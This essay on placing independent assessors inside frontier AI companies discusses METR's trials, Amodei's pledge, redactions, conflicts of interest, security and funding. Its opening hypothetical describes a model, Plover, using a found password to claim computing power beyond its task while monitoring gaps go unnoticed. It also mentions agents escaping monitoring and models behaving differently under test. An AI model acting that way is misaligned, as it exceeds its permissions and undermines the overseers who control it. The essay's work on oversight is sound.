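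Suppose a company finishes training a model called Plover on 1 March. For two months it uses Plover to write code and prepare training data for a successor, then retires it without releasing it. On 12 March a team lets Plover start experiments on the company's main computers, and nobody extends the monitoring to cover them. On 20 March Plover finds a password in a shared folder and uses it to claim far more computing power than its task needs. An engineer notices on 3 April, assumes a software fault is to blame, and resets the password.

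Remote testers would probably never hear of Plover, because companies usually call them in before a release. A company could still give them access, as some have with their best internal models. The testers might then run Plover in a simulation of the company's network and discover that it uses passwords it hasn't been given. That would be a valuable warning, but they wouldn't learn about the gap in the company's real monitoring.

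A yearly auditor who arrived in September could find the change of 12 March in the records, and perhaps the engineer's note about the password. The auditor could recommend that the company check the monitoring before giving a model new powers. This would help with later models, but by September the company might already have released the successor, trained on data that Plover prepared.

Embedded assessors could test the monitoring in March, or read the engineer's note in April and ask what had really happened. They could then press the company to check Plover's training data before using it. But they might easily miss the gap, since a large company makes thousands of such changes and a small team has to choose which to examine. If they found it and the company ignored them, they would have no power to switch Plover off. The government would learn of the problem only from their next public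 report, unless their agreement let them contact officials.

### The trials and Amodei's pledge

In the earliest trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. The trial was part of a wider pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, that also included Google, Meta and OpenAI. The employee found that Anthropic's monitoring missed some agents' activity completely, and Anthropic fixed one such gap within a day of hearing about it. METR thought another flaw would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems, which is good evidence for having assessors work on site.

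In the next trial, in July and August, METR and Redwood Research investigated what OpenAI's agents had done during the Hugging Face break-in. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million messages that agents had left for one another. They had to delegate much of this review to AI tools, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 of computing. The investigators could not question the model involved, and they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts.

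Dario Amodei proposed something more permanent on 12 September, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes his three steps for slowing AI development:

1. every frontier developer gives independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents;
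2. companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards that limit the pace of development;
3. democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with subjects such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day. Just before the essay came out, an Anthropic researcher had resigned and publicly accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The proposal relies less on government than Amodei's June essay did, and its embedded evaluators can only report dangerous models. In June, according to The Decoder, he wanted a government agency modelled on the FAA to be able to block them.

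In October Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

A METR team had already been inside Anthropic since 12 August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at around twice their earlier rate, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps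 80% of the acceleration. Officials would need this kind of information in Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, and testers could not have got it by examining a finished model.

The public saw only part of the evidence, however. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that the redactions mattered. Amodei had promised to let evaluators publish without Anthropic's editorial control, except for redactions for reasons such as security and commercial sensitivity. The METR agreement allowed Anthropic broader redactions, covering anything that wasn't already public, perhaps because the work began a month before his pledge.

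Anthropic's reason for the redactions is believable, because details of how a company speeds up its research would be very useful to a competitor. But readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing the redacted evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators. An official who read the full version could at least judge whether the redacted evidence supported the published conclusions.

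OpenAI has moved more cautiously. On 16 November it signed agreements with four independent assessors and said it was carrying out its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

### Whether assessors would come to think like the company

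Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, too many connections to Anthropic and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those staff. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants are much stricter. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a company could not normally take part in its audit.

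METR has publicly criticised Anthropic. In May 2026, about two months after the pilot, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey whose small sample and wording made it weak evidence about the overall risk. This is reassuring about METR's honesty, but assessors who come from the same circles as the company's staff may still overlook the same things as the staff do.

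Charnock and colleagues suggest several remedies. Assessors could disclose their connections, move to a different company after each review, and wait before taking a job with a company they had assessed. American law makes some senior bank examiners wait one year before doing paid work for a bank they supervised. Where there are too few people to rotate, the assessors' colleagues outside the company could check the findings. This last remedy seems the most practical for now, because it needs few people and lets assessors keep using what they have learned about the company. It would work better if the people checking came from a different organisation.

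Some companies might want an exit clause in the contract that lets them block publication of a report, leaving only a statement that a review took place. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to let assessors in, but the public would then see mostly favourable reports.

### Whether assessors would be a security risk

An assessor on site may overhear plans that have nothing to do with safety, and employees may say more in conversation than they would write down. Evaluators' security is also imperfect. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a digital key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information.

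The usual safeguards for sensitive material are background checks, company laptops, logs of what each assessor views, and a ban on taking copies home. With these, placing assessors inside a company could be safer than remote testing with equally deep access, because the company doesn't have to send sensitive material to a laboratory it can't protect. Assessors may also pose less risk than employees if they have to wait a year before joining a competitor and employees don't.

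However, some of these measures weaken the assessors' independence. If the company owns the laptop and reads the activity log, it can see what the assessors suspect and which employees they have talked to. An engineer with something awkward to report might keep quiet. The company could reduce this problem by letting only its security team read the log, and only to look for leaks.

Companies also worry about lawsuits, since a court can order them to hand over an outsider's findings. A court ordered the bank Capital One, for example, to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues propose that assessors tell the company about any such demand and ask the court to keep the material confidential, but they accept that some legal risk is unavoidable.

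### Whether there are enough qualified people

In one of the trials, one person needed three weeks to examine part of one company's monitoring. Placing a permanent team at every frontier developer would require far more people. Many would have to come from organisations that already test models before release, which could weaken that testing.

Funding seems less of a problem. If six developers each hosted six assessors, at $500,000 a year per assessor in salary and overheads, the total would be $18 million a year. METR alone raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Computing could cost more than the assessors. If each team ran one analysis a month as expensive as the one at OpenAI, computing would add about $29 million a year.

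Charnock and colleagues suggest saving effort with standard contracts and a company employee who arranges access, and they expect the number of evaluators to grow with demand. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and letting several organisations combine their expertise. Accenture could add people much faster than a small nonprofit. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). However, a firm that hires quickly may send people who can follow a checklist but can't tell when a model is behaving differently because it suspects it is being tested.

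Assessors are in short supply, so it makes sense to start with a few companies and subjects. Waiting for more assessors isn't a good idea, because people can hardly learn to assess a frontier developer from the inside without doing it.

### Who should employ them

Government employees would be the hardest for a company to ignore if a law gave them the right to be there. Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent, but a bank can't ask those officials to leave. In the United States, CAISI is small and lacked a permanent director in early November. After the June export controls, engineers might talk less freely to someone from the Commerce Department than to someone from METR. The British institute is better funded but has no legal right to enter a company.

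A paid auditor can grow quickly, but it needs the company's business. Under Anthropic's own rules, an evaluator should not depend on the company financially, yet Anthropic is paying Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic admitted in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses use AI, so it has a further reason to stay on good terms with developers.

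METR took no fee from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the analysis. A nonprofit can therefore avoid the worst conflict of interest, but it still depends on donors and on an invitation the company can withdraw.

For the next few years, nonprofits look like the best employers for the assessors, if governments change how they are funded and who receives their findings. Developers could pay a compulsory charge, like the one that finances New York's new office, into a common fund for salaries and computing. A public body could accredit the assessors and assign teams to companies. Brundage and colleagues want such an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees company accountants, with the power to revoke accreditation. The assessors' contracts should also let them send serious findings to that body or to CAISSI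 without the company's redactions. A law would eventually have to guarantee their access, since a company is most likely to withdraw an invitation when the assessors have found something serious.
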